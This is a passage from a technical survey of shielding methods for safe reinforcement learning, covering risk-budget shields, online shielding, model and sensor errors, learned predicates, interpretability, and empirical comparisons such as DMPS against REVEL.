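A shield can make an assumption about the paths it does not observe. The optimistic shield of Heck and colleagues assumes that the agent would have behaved as safely as possible on all of them. It adds up the extra risk the agent has taken on the present path and allows a new choice only if

Σ Pr(*h*_k) · [*Q*_min(*s*_k, *d*_k) − *V*_min(*s*_k)] ≤ ν − *V*_min(*s*₀).

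Here *d*_k is the agent's choice at step *k*, which may be a random mixture of actions, and Pr(*h*_k) is the probability of the path up to that point. The weighting is necessary because a risk on a path that occurs half the time adds only half its value to the overall probability.

The pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the other paths and the agent's future actions. It adds up how much safer the agent has been than the most dangerous possible policy, and allows a risky choice only when this total is large enough to guarantee that the limit is met.

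The two shields can treat the same choice differently. If the drone takes the first shortcut with a probability of one half, its lowest achievable risk rises by 0.045, from 0.1 to 0.145. The optimistic shield permits an increase of up to 0.1, so it allows the choice. The pessimistic shield starts from the most dangerous policy, which has a risk of 0.271, and requires a reduction of at least 0.071. The choice reduces the risk by only 0.0405, so the shield blocks it. If the drone then took the second shortcut every time, its total risk would be 0.2305, which is over the limit of 0.2.

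The optimistic shield never interferes with a policy that is within the limit, but it may let other policies exceed the limit. At the building, it allows the crash on both sides. The pessimistic shield always enforces the limit, but it blocks the crash on both sides even though allowing it on one side would be acceptable. In Heck and colleagues' experiments, the pessimistic shield allowed no more than a shield that permits only the safest actions.

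### Saturated shields

A saturated shield enforces the limit and cannot allow any more policies without breaking it. At the building, one saturated shield allows the crash in the east and another allows it in the west. A third allows it on each side with a probability of up to one half. All three keep the total risk at 0.5 or below, and none is more permissive than the others. The designer therefore has to decide where the agent may take risks, or let a procedure decide.

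Heck and colleagues use the agent's experience to decide which actions a shield should allow. Their procedure starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then goes through a log of choices the agent has proposed, each with the history before it. It adds a choice to the allowed set if even the most dangerous policy that the shield would then permit stays within the limit. The order of the choices matters because allowing one risky choice can rule out another. With enough data, the result approaches a saturated shield.

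The procedure can also run while the agent acts, but it may update the shield only between episodes. If it made updates during an episode, a drone blown east could propose an action that would crash it there, and the procedure would accept because the drone would still have been safe if blown west. If the wind had blown the drone west instead, the procedure would have accepted a crash there for the same reason. The drone would therefore crash whichever way the wind blew, even though each update looked safe on its own.

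Heck and colleagues tested these shields on a slippery corridor, a power-management problem and two drone delivery tasks. The table shows results for an agent trained only for reward, with a limit of 20%. Each pair gives the probability of entering an unsafe state, then the share of the agent's actions that the shield allowed.

| Task | No shield | Safest actions only | Additive δ-shield | Built while acting | Built from a log | Built from a log, no memory |
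|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 12.5% | 0% / 2% | 12.5% / 74% | 12.5% / 94% | 12.5% / 97% | 12.5% / 74% |
| Power management | 47.9% | 0% / 77% | 47.9% / 100% | 6.2% / 87% | 9.7% / 91% | 15.5% / 92% |
| Drone, smaller | 24.0% | 0% / 21% | 24.0% / 100% | 16.0% / 54% | 20.0% / 66% | 5.4% / 24% |
| Drone, larger | 91.2% | 0% / 16% | 13.9% / 92% | 19.7% / 73% | 20.0% / 74% | 0% / 16% |

The δ-shield exceeded the limit in two of these four tasks, and in 12 of the 36 combinations of task, agent and limit that Heck and colleagues tried. The shields built from experience stayed within the limit and allowed far more actions than just the safest ones. In the larger drone task, however, the δ-shield allowed more actions than they did and happened to stay within the limit. In the corridor, every shield blocked some of the agent's actions, even though the agent stayed within the limit without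 one. The impossibility theorem implies that some interference of this kind is unavoidable.

The last column shows how much it helps a shield to remember history. A shield without memory makes the same decision in a state regardless of the path that led there, so it needs less data. Such a shield worked well in power management, but in the drone tasks it blocked most of the actions that a shield with memory could allow.

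The shield built while the agent acts used less than 500 megabytes of additional memory and handled between 700 and 1,800 decisions per second on one processor core, compared with 2,200 to 2,900 for a shield that allows only the safest actions. In most cases, 40,000 construction steps were enough to come close to the highest permissiveness reached. However, the method needs the environment's exact probabilities, and the largest model had only 87,000 states.

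### Making the remaining risk part of the state

The agent can also tell the shield how it intends to divide its risk between the possible paths. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a number *q* to the state, which is the risk the agent may still take. It starts at ν. At each step, the agent chooses an action, or a random mixture of actions, and announces an allowance for every state that might follow. The shield enforces two conditions:

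1. The average of the new allowances, weighted by the probabilities of the states, is at most *q*.
2. The allowance for each state is at least *V*_min of that state, since the agent could not keep to a smaller one.

The first condition keeps the average allowance over all paths at or below ν. *V*_min is 1 in an unsafe state, so any path that enters an unsafe state must have an allowance of 1. The probability of entering an unsafe state therefore cannot exceed ν.

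On the delivery route, the drone can keep track of its remaining risk allowance instead of its whole history. It starts with an allowance of 0.2. If it takes the first shortcut, the 10% chance of a crash uses up 0.1. The remaining 0.1 applies only to the 90% of cases in which it survives, so its allowance becomes 0.1/0.9, or about 0.111. The second shortcut requires 0.19, so the drone can't always take it. It can take the detour, which requires 0.1, or choose the shortcut at random about 12% of the time, which would bring its overall risk to exactly 0.2. If it skips the first shortcut, it keeps the full 0.2 and may take the second.

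At the building, the drone starts with an allowance of 0.5. It can announce an allowance of 1 for the east and 0 for the west, the reverse, or 0.5 for each. The announcement gives the shield information it lacks in the impossibility theorem, which covers shields that work with any policy and receive no announcements. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the best policy in the enlarged problem is also the best of all policies within the limit. An ordinary learning algorithm such as PPO can search for this policy. But the shield does not work with an already trained policy that makes no announcements.

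The method needs *V*_min, or a slight overestimate of it, for every state. Value iteration, the usual algorithm, approaches *V*_min from below, so stopping early would make states look safer than they are. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use interval iteration, a variant that also computes an upper bound.

They tested the shield with risk limits between 0.1% and 5%. In one task, an agent had to cross a 20 × 20 grid with at most a 1% risk of falling into lava, although 4% of its moves went in a random direction. Another task was a version of Pacman whose safety model had more than 100,000 states, even without the coins. The shielded agents stayed within the limit throughout training and earned more reward than agents trained with CPO or PPO-Lagrangian. In the lava tasks, they learned much more slowly than unshielded PPO, which took the direct, dangerous route.

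Later work does not require exact probabilities. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* applies the first condition to the worst-case probabilities consistent with the data. Under mild assumptions, its shield admits exactly those policies that stay within the limit in that worst case.

The ProSh algorithm of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues replaces *V*_min with a learned critic and limits the expected total cost instead of a probability. If every estimate is within Δ of the true value, the expected cost exceeds the limit by at most 2Δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and Δ = 0.01, the excess could be as large as 2, so the bound guarantees nothing if the cost is a probability, which can't exceed 1. ProSh stayed under its cost limit throughout training on two simulated running robots. In two harder navigation tasks, its cost varied between runs and sometimes exceeded the limit.

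*RECREG* sets a risk allowance for each step in advance, such as ν/*T* in an episode of *T* steps, so that the allowances add up to at most ν. The learned policy may act only if the risk of taking its action and then following the backup policy is below that step's allowance. This is simpler, but it can leave much of the permitted risk unused. On the three-stage delivery route, an equal split allows 0.067 per step. The final crossing alone has a risk of 0.1, so the backup policy would make every decision and the drone would never use a shortcut.

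### Computing risks shortly before a decision

All these shields need risk estimates, and computing them for every state in advance can take too long. Online shielding (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020, *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*) computes them only for states the agent may soon reach. It suits agents that do not have to decide at every step. For example, a service robot in a corridor has no choice to make until it reaches the next junction. While it drives there, the shield calculates where the other robots could be when it arrives and how risky each exit would be. Unlike model predictive shielding, which tests one backup policy, online shielding evaluates every available exit and lets the agent choose among those it allows.

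Könighofer and colleagues tested the method on a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which a snake chooses its direction only at crossings. The shield computed the lowest possible probability of a collision within a fixed number of steps after the next crossing. In the worst case, this took less than a second for up to 17 steps and about three seconds for 20. The time grew exponentially with the number of steps, and close to 30 steps the slowest computations took minutes. In a similar setting, computing a complete shield in advance for only ten steps had taken about six hours.

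With a horizon of 15 steps, one shielded agent never lost a training game through a collision. It then won 96 of 100 test games with the shield still in place, compared with 54 for an agent trained and tested without one. In a later test, Könighofer and colleagues removed the shield after training. An agent that had trained with the shield won 698 of 1,000 games, while one that had trained without it won 870. Both won more than 900 when tested with a shield.

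The method's computing time has no upper limit, so the agent must be able to wait for the shield to finish. Like any check that looks a fixed number of steps ahead, it can also let the snake enter a position where every exit is dangerous.

### A longer horizon does not keep an account

A longer horizon would reveal such positions earlier, but it would not enforce an overall limit. On the delivery route, each check already covers everything up to the final crossing, yet the drone still exceeds the overall limit because the check at the second shortcut allows the full 0.2 again.

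The rule-based and planning methods described earlier also do not account for the risk an agent has already taken. A probabilistic logic shield reweights each action by its probability of being safe, while robust model predictive shielding and approximate model-based shielding evaluate each action separately.

To enforce a limit on risk over the whole run, a rule or a planner has to keep track of risk. A rule can do so if the state includes how much risk is still allowed. A planner that computes a complete policy in advance can check the limit directly, because the policy specifies what the agent would do on every path. Most planners for robots instead make a new plan at every step. They would have to hold each new plan to the amount of risk that the previous plan allowed from the state the robot has reached.

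## When the model, the sensors or the rules are wrong

Every guarantee described so far holds only if the environment model covers everything that can happen, the agent reads its state correctly, and the specification includes every danger. Model errors do the most harm to methods that simulate many steps. Symbolic methods are most vulnerable to sensor errors, because one wrong symbol can make a rule allow an unsafe action or block a safe one. A danger missing from the specification affects both planning-based and symbolic methods.

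### How a small model error grows

Suppose a car's model uses a deceleration of 8 m/s² for full braking, but the real figure is 7.6 m/s². Over one step of 0.1 seconds, the prediction is wrong by 0.04 m/s in speed and 2 millimetres in position. From 100 km/h, the model predicts a stop after 48.2 metres, while the real car needs 50.8. The position error grows from 2 millimetres to 2.5 metres in 35 steps because every step after the first starts from a speed that is already wrong.

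How fast errors grow depends on the system. Suppose each step multiplies the existing error by *L* and then adds a new error of 1 cm. After *k* steps, the total is (*L*^*k* − 1)/(*L* − 1) centimetres, or *k* centimetres if *L* = 1.

| Steps | *L* = 0.9 | *L* = 1 | *L* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 cm | 1 cm | 1 cm |
| 10 | 6.5 cm | 10 cm | 16 cm |
| 35 | 9.7 cm | 35 cm | 271 cm |

A controller that steers a car back to the middle of its lane keeps *L* below 1. For a pole that is tipping over, *L* is above 1, so a simulation soon becomes useless.

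*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists several remedies for the errors that accumulate in learned models, including shorter horizons and groups of networks that estimate their own uncertainty, and concludes that none of them eliminates the problem. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network, consistently stopped errors from exploding. Without it, models trained on random behaviour stayed stable when tested on random actions, but their errors exploded on the actions of more skilled agents. A planner looks for skilled actions, so a test on random ones is weak evidence of how well the model will work for planning. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that a short simulation can be useful without showing that a safety condition holds over a long horizon.

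With an invariant, by contrast, the guarantee holds for any number of steps if the proof allows for the largest possible error in one step, as REVEL's worst-case model does. But the system then has to act more cautiously. A car travelling at 100 km/h has to start braking 2.5 metres earlier to allow for brakes 5% weaker than expected, and 12 metres earlier to allow for brakes 20% weaker. Neither margin would be enough on ice, where the car would need 193 metres to stop if it could brake at only 2 m/s².

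### Detecting a wrong model while the agent acts

A wide margin is unnecessary when the model is accurate, so in *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) adjust the margin as the robot moves. Their robots use a safety critic trained inside a learned world model, so the model's errors carry over to the critic. In one test, they trained the model on 1,500 simulated drives, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast.

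Two existing filters meant to respond to uncertainty let the car crash. One measures how much the predictions of several networks differ, but the networks all made the same mistake. The other compares the critic's estimate with a second estimate based on the next state. Both estimates came from the same faulty training, so comparing them did not reveal the error.

Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with what the camera shows one step later. They draw a ball around the next predicted state, whose radius grows with recent errors up to a fixed limit, and use the lowest safety value inside the ball. In the slippery zone, the errors rose sharply, the ball expanded, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle in time.

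They also tested a simulated robot arm that had to move a globe onto a shelf without knocking over a vase. When they gave the model delayed images or the wrong time step, their filter completed the task most often, although more of its runs ended unfinished than without these errors. The filter based on disagreement between networks had the fewest failures, but it often made the robot stall. On a real arm carrying a tomato in a dustpan, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best alternative when the images were delayed. It took 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 or 18 for the others.

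The method has no formal safety guarantee. Its theorem limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius of the ball, but the limit is loose. With the settings for the simulated arm, it is 47% of the steps in a 100-step run. The filter also has to observe an error before it can respond. If a car reaches the ice too close to a wall, the filter will detect the slippery road too late for the car to stop.

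### Learning what the symbols mean

Symbolic rules refer to predicates, which are statements about the state that are either true or false, such as "there is a pedestrian in front". A camera supplies only pixels, so a neural network has to infer which predicates are true. Labelling every predicate in thousands of images takes a lot of work, and two methods from 2026 need less labelling.

In *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Han, Dastani and Wang (2026) tested their method, NSAM, on puzzles. In one, the agent sees a Sudoku board with handwritten digits and fills in one cell per step. The designer writes down which boards are possible (no cell contains both a 1 and a 2) and when each action is allowed (the agent may write a 1 only if the row and column have none). The agent gets no labels for the digits and finds out only whether each move broke a rule.

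1. A neural network reads the image and assigns a probability to each possible description of the board. A logical circuit built from the designer's constraints gives impossible descriptions a probability of zero.
2. NSAM takes the most probable description and removes every action that the rules forbid in it. The policy chooses among the rest.
3. NSAM adds up the probabilities of all descriptions in which the chosen move would be allowed. Training moves this total towards 1 if the move was legal and towards 0 if it was not.

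The rules let the agent learn more from each mistake. After training on a single illegal move, an agent using PPO-Lagrangian avoided only that move, while one using NSAM also became less likely to make related illegal moves.

The table gives the share of training episodes with a violation for five of the 16 tasks. The third column gives the results for Yang and colleagues' method.

| Task | PPO | Probabilistic logic shield | NSAM |
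|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, 5 × 5 | 100% | 18.3% | 4.3% |
| Placing ten queens on a chessboard | 100% | 98.2% | 1.5% |
| Graph colouring, fourth graph | 100% | 11.2% | 0.2% |
| Sudoku from images, 2 × 2 | 60.0% | 16.1% | 6.1% |
| Sudoku from images, 5 × 5 | 100% | 53.7% | 2.5% |

Most of NSAM's violations came early, before the network had learned to read the board. These violations do no harm in a puzzle, but a robot that learned the predicate "pedestrian" this way would have to hit pedestrians during training. The rules also cover only the next move, so a digit can be legal now and still leave another cell with no possible entry.

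Using only the most probable description is risky too. Suppose a camera gives a 40% chance that the road is clear, a 30% chance that a pedestrian is on the left half and a 30% chance that one is on the right. The most probable description is a clear road, so NSAM would let a car drive on, despite a 60% chance that someone is in the way.

In *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) train predicates for robots that work near people. An expert writes rules, for example that a scene is unsafe if the robot is holding scissors and the scissors are close to a person. An existing object detector finds the robot, the scissors and the person, and a small network gives each predicate a value between 0 and 1. The system multiplies the values of predicates joined by "and", so 0.9 for "holding" and 0.8 for "close" give 0.72. Every step is differentiable,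 so a label for the whole rule is enough to train the predicates in it.

The system correctly judged 92% of scenes in photographs of real robots when it handled all seven kinds of situation together, compared with 44% and 55% for two general vision-language models. It also learned distinctions that depend on the object, for example that holding a cup above a laptop is dangerous but holding a towel there is not. Predicates learned on some objects and tasks remained accurate on others.

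At 92% accuracy, a robot that checked ten images would misjudge at least one of them 57% of the time if errors were independent. In practice, successive images look alike, so the robot might overlook the same pair of scissors for several seconds. Ye and colleagues tested the system on still images and did not use it to control a robot. They also note that the system has no information about an object its detector misses.

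### What a misread state does to a guarantee

A shield's proof assumes that the shield is given the true state. Suppose the car is at *d* = 5 and *v* = 3, but its sensor reports *d* = 6. The braking-distance rule then allows coasting, after which the car hits the wall however hard it brakes, even if every later reading is correct. A planner that starts its simulation from *d* = 6 makes the same mistake.

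A designer can subtract the largest possible error from a measured distance, as Hunt and colleagues do. A true-or-false predicate allows no such margin, because a network either detects the pedestrian or does not. Sensor errors are therefore a bigger problem for symbolic methods than for planners, although a planner that relies on the same predicates has the same weakness.

A shield can also account for several possible states. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, the network outputs a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%, and the shield allows only actions that are safe in all of them. In simulations of a robot following the centre line of a taxiway, this generally led to fewer failures than relying on a single estimate. But higher confidence requires larger sets, and at 99% or more the robot was very likely to end up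 with no permitted action. The chosen probability also holds only if the robot meets the same mix of situations as in the calibration data, and the shield can alter that mix because it changes where the robot goes.

### Tracking every state the agent might be in

Sometimes the sensors work but do not show everything, as when another robot is out of sight. Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, built a shield that keeps a list of every state the agent might be in. After each action, it updates the list to the states the agent could have reached, leaving out any that contradict the new observation. It allows an action only if, whatever the agent observes next, a single course of action will be safe from every state on the updated list.

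An agent that is unsure of its state needs a single action that is safe in every state it might be in, even if each of those states is recoverable on its own. Suppose a robot in thick smoke is on one of two ledges and can't tell which. It has to step left on the first and right on the second. It could escape from either ledge if it knew its position, but without that knowledge it has no safe move.

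The shield needs to know which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. If it only has to avoid unsafe states, its model may include extra transitions but must not omit any possible ones, as with the abstractions of Alshiekh and colleagues.

Carr and colleagues tested the shield in six grid worlds, with tasks such as saving fuel or avoiding other robots. In two versions, they removed the shield after 1,000 episodes, either at once or by applying it less and less often. The table gives the average number of violations across the six worlds, with at most one per episode.

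| Setting | During 5,000 training episodes | After training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed at once | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

The gradual version shows that an agent can learn most of what its shield enforces, but only the permanent shield prevented every violation. Giving the agent the list of possible states without the shield did not make it safe. The shield also sped up learning in most of the worlds, because episodes no longer ended in early crashes.

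The drawback is that the list ignores probability, so a state with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the true one restricts the agent as much as a state with a 49% chance. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, tested Carr and colleagues' shield on agents whose sensors often misread the state. In a taxiing task, the shield blocked almost every run at the start because it found no safe course of action.

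Their own shield uses labelled data to estimate a range for the probability of each misreading. It then tracks every probability distribution over the states that is consistent with those ranges, and allows an action only if its chance of being safe is at least β under all of these distributions. The table compares this shield with a simpler version that uses a single estimate for each probability. The figures for each shield are from the setting at which it had the fewest failures.

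| Shield | Taxiing: failed | Taxiing: stuck | Obstacle grid: failed | Obstacle grid: stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of possible states | – | Almost all | 1–2% | 98–99% |
| Single probability estimates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 16% | 52% |
| Ranges of probabilities | 25.5% | 21.5% | 6% | 80% |

The agents in these tests moved exactly as the model predicted, and with perfect sensors the underlying shield would have prevented every failure. All the failures in the table therefore come from misread states. The formal guarantee is also weak, since β = 0.95 ensures only a 36% chance of staying safe for 20 steps (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). Tracking all the distributions was too slow for the two larger tasks, which had 82 and 344 states.

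### Dangers missing from the rules

In nearly all of this work, a person writes the rules. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* assumes that an engineer or domain expert supplies the initial specification. Ye and colleagues have experts write the rules because they think the institution responsible for the robot should decide what counts as safe. Han and colleagues leave wrong or unknown constraints to future work.

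Planning further ahead does not fill a gap in the rules, because a simulated future that ends in an unlisted accident counts as safe. A planner that maximises reward may even be more likely to find the gap. Pflueger and Everett's shield needs no list of dangers, but it is only a partial exception because it can miss accidents that its simulator treats as reversible.

Software can find some mistakes in a specification. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) reports that even people with a working knowledge of temporal logic make such mistakes, and offers automatic checks for rules that hold only trivially. For example, a test drive on which the crossing light never comes on satisfies the rule "when the crossing light is on, the car stops" without testing it. At run time, the adaptive system's monitor can catch violated assumptions.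 Neither method can detect a missing rule if the accident that rule should have prevented breaks no listed rule or assumption.

### Can people inspect a shield?

People sometimes argue that symbolic rules are safer than neural networks because anyone can read them. A finished shield, however, is usually a table with an entry for every state and is about as hard to read as a network. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, turn such tables into small decision trees, which classify a state through a series of simple questions, at three levels:

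1. The first tree sorts states into safe (every action is acceptable), critical (only some are), dangerous (none is, but nothing has happened yet) and unsafe.
2. A second tree shows which actions the shield allows in states like the current one.
3. A third shows how a blocked action could lead to an accident even if the agent then behaved as safely as possible.

In their example, a car is at position 3, an obstacle is at position 7, and the proposed action is to keep the car's speed. The third tree shows that the car would reach position 5 and then hit the obstacle within two steps, even if it braked. Unlike a list of forbidden actions, this kind of explanation shows a delayed danger.

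For a car on a three-lane highway, the shield's table had 232,216 entries, and a single tree needed 555 nodes to represent it. With the new method, the first tree had 57 nodes and the second had about 45 on average. The trees reproduce the shield's decisions exactly. They are easiest to follow when the user supplies helpful terms, such as the distance to the nearest vehicle. Rieder and colleagues measured the size of the trees but did not study whether people understand them, which they left to future work.

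Earlier evidence suggests that a readable format may not be enough. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) examined 25 papers that called temporal logic interpretable and found that none had tested this on people. In their own experiment, 62 participants read specifications for a team of robots playing capture the flag and, for each one, judged whether every plan that obeyed it would win. They were right 45% of the time on average, with no significant difference between formulas, English versions and decision trees.

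The participants did well on valid specifications but tended to approve invalid ones. When a specification left room for a losing plan, they were wrong more often than right. This error matters most for a shield, because such a specification fails to rule out something it should. Most participants had little or no training in formal methods, and those with more did somewhat better but also tended to be overconfident. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) likewise found misunderstandings of temporal logic among people with training.

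Readability helps engineers correct existing rules. An engineer who sees in a tree that a car may accelerate three metres behind a lorry can fix the rule or the model. But the trees come from the same model and specification as the shield. The highway shield's trees show how it keeps the car 20 metres from other vehicles. If the designer forgot about pedestrians, the trees will leave them out too, even though they describe the shield correctly.

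## Direct comparisons and what each method requires

Researchers have rarely tested a planner and a verified neurosymbolic method on the same tasks. Most papers compare a new shield with unshielded methods, such as CPO, or with an older shield of the same kind. Krasowski and colleagues found 47 papers on provably safe reinforcement learning, but no comprehensive comparison of the methods. In the most direct test since then, Banerjee and colleagues compared their planner DMPS with the neurosymbolic system REVEL on five tasks.

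### A planner against REVEL

When the shield rejects the network's action, DMPS plans a better one, while REVEL switches to a simple verified controller. Both methods are safe by construction, so the test measures how much reward each one earns and how often its shield has to intervene.

The table gives the average return over five training runs, with the standard deviation after the ± sign. MPS is the version of the planner's shield that falls back on a fixed backup policy.

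| Task | Return, DMPS | Return, MPS | Return, REVEL | Interventions per episode, REVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle beside the route | 32.7 ± 0.3 | 8.6 ± 47.9 | −41.6 ± 52.7 | 4.0 |
| Obstacle on the route | 20.2 ± 15.2 | −1.8 ± 3.2 | 9.3 ± 21.1 | 33.8 |
| Mountain car | 81.2 ± 0.3 | 85.1 ± 1.8 | 11.4 ± 34.1 | 4.0 |
| Road | 22.7 ± 0.0 | 22.7 ± 0.0 | 9.7 ± 16.4 | 0.8 |
| Road, 2D | 24.0 ± 0.2 | 24.0 ± 0.2 | 11.2 ± 16.5 | 0.0 |

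DMPS earned more reward than REVEL in all five tasks, and by the end of training neither DMPS nor MPS intervened in any task. Banerjee and colleagues write that DMPS and MPS both consistently outperformed REVEL, but REVEL did better than MPS when the obstacle was on the route.

REVEL's results varied widely between runs. In the two road tasks, the standard deviation is larger than the average, which suggests that REVEL solved the task in some runs and failed in others. A t-test on these figures gives clear evidence of a difference between DMPS and REVEL on the mountain car task and weaker evidence on the task with the obstacle beside the route. In the other three tasks, the difference could be due to chance.

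Planning explains only part of the gap. MPS does not plan for reward, but it did as well as DMPS on both roads and slightly better on the mountain car. DMPS uses the learning algorithm TD3. TD3 with only a penalty for violations matched DMPS on both roads and with the obstacle beside the route, and had no violations at the end of training. REVEL's code uses DDPG, the older algorithm that TD3 improves on, so some of REVEL's deficit may come from the learning algorithm.

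Banerjee and colleagues also replaced the rewards from REVEL's original tests with more standard ones because they considered the originals unusual. With the original rewards, Anderson and colleagues had found REVEL competitive with DDPG.

The choice of tasks probably also favoured the planner. All five come from REVEL's original ten, but none involves randomness. The omitted ones include two noisy road tasks and a cruise-control task in which the car ahead accelerates at random. REVEL's worst-case model covers such disturbances, whereas DMPS needs a simulator that predicts the next state exactly.

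Banerjee and colleagues also left REVEL out of their eight tasks with moving obstacles, because it requires a worst-case model of the environment, which would have been hard to build for those tasks. These are the only tasks in which the DMPS and MPS shields still had to intervene at the end of training, so it is unknown how REVEL would have performed where shielding mattered most.

The two papers share an author, Isil Dillig, and the later one used the existing REVEL code. This makes a basic error in running REVEL less likely, but it also means the comparison was not independent.

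### How much the set-up matters

A newer comparison shows how much such results depend on the details of the experiment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* tests a shield that uses a learned model against MPS, DMPS, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. On the mountain car task, the new shield earned a reward of 91.3, against 85.1 for MPS and 81.2 for DMPS, and all three were safe in every test.

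The averages for MPS and DMPS match those of Banerjee and colleagues, so the task is presumably the same. But PPO-Lagrangian earned 73.2 here and −21.3 in the earlier paper. That 94-point difference between two tests of the same algorithm is larger than the 70-point difference between DMPS and REVEL.

In the harder of two cart-and-pole tasks, the methods without a shield earned far more reward but were less safe. PPO-Lagrangian averaged 171 and stayed safe only 81% of the time, and CPO averaged 152 and stayed safe 98% of the time. The three shields were always safe and earned between 31 and 65, with DMPS the highest.

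### Where to put the rules

*Managing Action Preconditions in Neuro-Symbolic RL* (Oswald, Deuser and Bräunl, 2026) compares three ways of giving an agent the same symbolic rules. The neural policy handles movement, and the rules state when the agent may take an action that changes its surroundings. For example, a robot arm may close its gripper only if the fingers are open, it is not already holding anything and it has reached the block.

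- The **verifier** applies the rules only after training. It blocks actions that the rules forbid, and if the policy proposes no such action but exactly one is allowed, it carries that action out.
- The **enforcer** applies the rules during training too. It takes an allowed action as soon as the conditions hold, so the policy only has to learn where to move.
- The **learner** trains a network to imitate the rules and then acts without consulting them.

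The three methods were tested on a maze, a robot arm and a taxi route. In the maze, the agent has to find a key in a closed box, unlock a door, put the key down and pick up a ball, and it is rewarded only at the end. The arm has to lift a block to a target. The taxi has to collect and deliver a passenger on a map of 741 street junctions in New York.

| Method | Maze: success | Arm: training steps to reach the baseline's final level | Taxi: success on new trips |
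|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 88.8% ± 6.1 | about 250,000 | – |
| Verifier | 90.0% ± 8.4 | about 250,000 | 70.8% ± 2.2 |
| Enforcer | 98.2% ± 0.3 | about 100,000 | 68.4% ± 4.4 |
| Learner | 93.8% ± 7.3 | about 100,000 | 64.0% ± 2.1 |

The enforcer performed best in the maze, and its results barely varied between runs. The verifier's gain in the maze was small compared with the variation between runs, because it cannot help an agent that never learned to reach the right place. In the arm task, every method eventually succeeded about 97% of the time, so the rules only made learning faster. In the taxi task, the verifier did best, but its small lead over the enforcer was within the variation between runs. The learner did worst in that task, despite six times as much training.

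These figures measure task success, and Oswald and colleagues did not count safety violations. Much of the benefit probably comes from taking useful actions automatically, which an ordinary shield does not do. Only the verifier and the enforcer guarantee that the agent never takes an action whose conditions are unmet, and this guarantee holds only if the rules and the reading of the state are correct. The learner's network can drift from the rules it imitates.

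The rules also depend only on the current state, so a rule that lets a robot put down whatever it is holding would let it leave a box in the only doorway. The enforcer would be more likely than the verifier to make this mistake, since it acts whenever the rules allow it. In these tasks an allowed action is usually also useful, but Oswald and colleagues expect the choice to become harder when many actions are allowed at once.

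### What to do with an unsafe action

Krasowski and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison. They computed one invariant for each task and used it to check every method's actions, so the methods differed only in how they dealt with unsafe ones:

- **Replacement** substitutes another safe action, in the main tests one chosen at random.
- **Projection** substitutes the safe action closest to the one the agent proposed.
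- **Masking** lets the agent choose only among safe actions.

The three methods were tested on an inverted pendulum and a simulated quadrotor that had to hover despite random disturbances, using five learning algorithms and ten runs of each. All three prevented every violation. Replacement earned the most reward on average, but the ranking depended on the algorithm. The table shows the quadrotor's reward after training for three of the five algorithms. Values closer to zero are better.

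| Learning algorithm | No safety check | Replacement | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.86 | −0.39 | −0.31 | −0.43 |
| PPO, discrete actions | −0.11 | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| TD3 | −0.90 | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.16 |

Without a safety check, TD3 and PPO with continuous actions had violation rates of about 95% even after training. PPO with discrete actions had no violations and earned slightly more reward than it did with any of the three methods.

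Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless a suitable optimisation problem is already available. Projection picks the closest safe action, which often lies on the edge of what is allowed and leaves the agent with few safe actions at the next step. With the learning algorithm SAC, projection changed 52% of the quadrotor's actions, while replacement changed 5%. Small numerical errors can also leave the optimisation without a solution.

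How a method corrects unsafe actions affects comparisons between planning and symbolic methods. REVEL and MPS use replacement, while SPICE and predictive safety filters use projection. If SPICE does worse than REVEL on a task, the cause may be projection rather than SPICE's shorter horizon. Penalizing unsafe proposals can also change the result. For PPO with discrete actions, a penalty raised the reward under projection from −0.34 to −0.24 and cut the share of corrected actions from 46% to 2%.

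The quadrotor has only six state variables, and the checks relied on a conversion that requires too much computation for larger systems. The ranking may therefore not hold for more complex robots.

### Requirements and costs

The following table compares the main methods. The times come from different tasks and computers, so they show only rough orders of magnitude.

| Method | Model needed | Horizon covered | Guarantee | Cost before use | Cost per step | Main weakness |
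|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shield computed as a game | Finite abstraction and temporal-logic rules | Unlimited | Worst case, if the abstraction is correct | Seconds for small models; grows exponentially with the number of variables | Table lookup | Too many states in large environments |
| Monitor proved by an expert | Equations of motion and a controller | Unlimited | Worst case, if the equations are correct | Expert modelling and proof | Evaluating a formula | Needs an expert for each new system |
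| REVEL | Hand-built worst-case model, linear in each region; verified starting controller | Whole episode in tests (100 or 200 steps) | Worst case within that horizon | One minute to seven hours of proof search per training run | One worst-case prediction | Model is hard to build |
| Probabilistic logic shield | Rules and sensor probabilities | One to three steps in practice | Next step no more dangerous on average, if the probabilities are correct | Writing rules; seconds to compile them | 0.01 s for one step ahead, 27 s for four | Computation grows too fast with the horizon |
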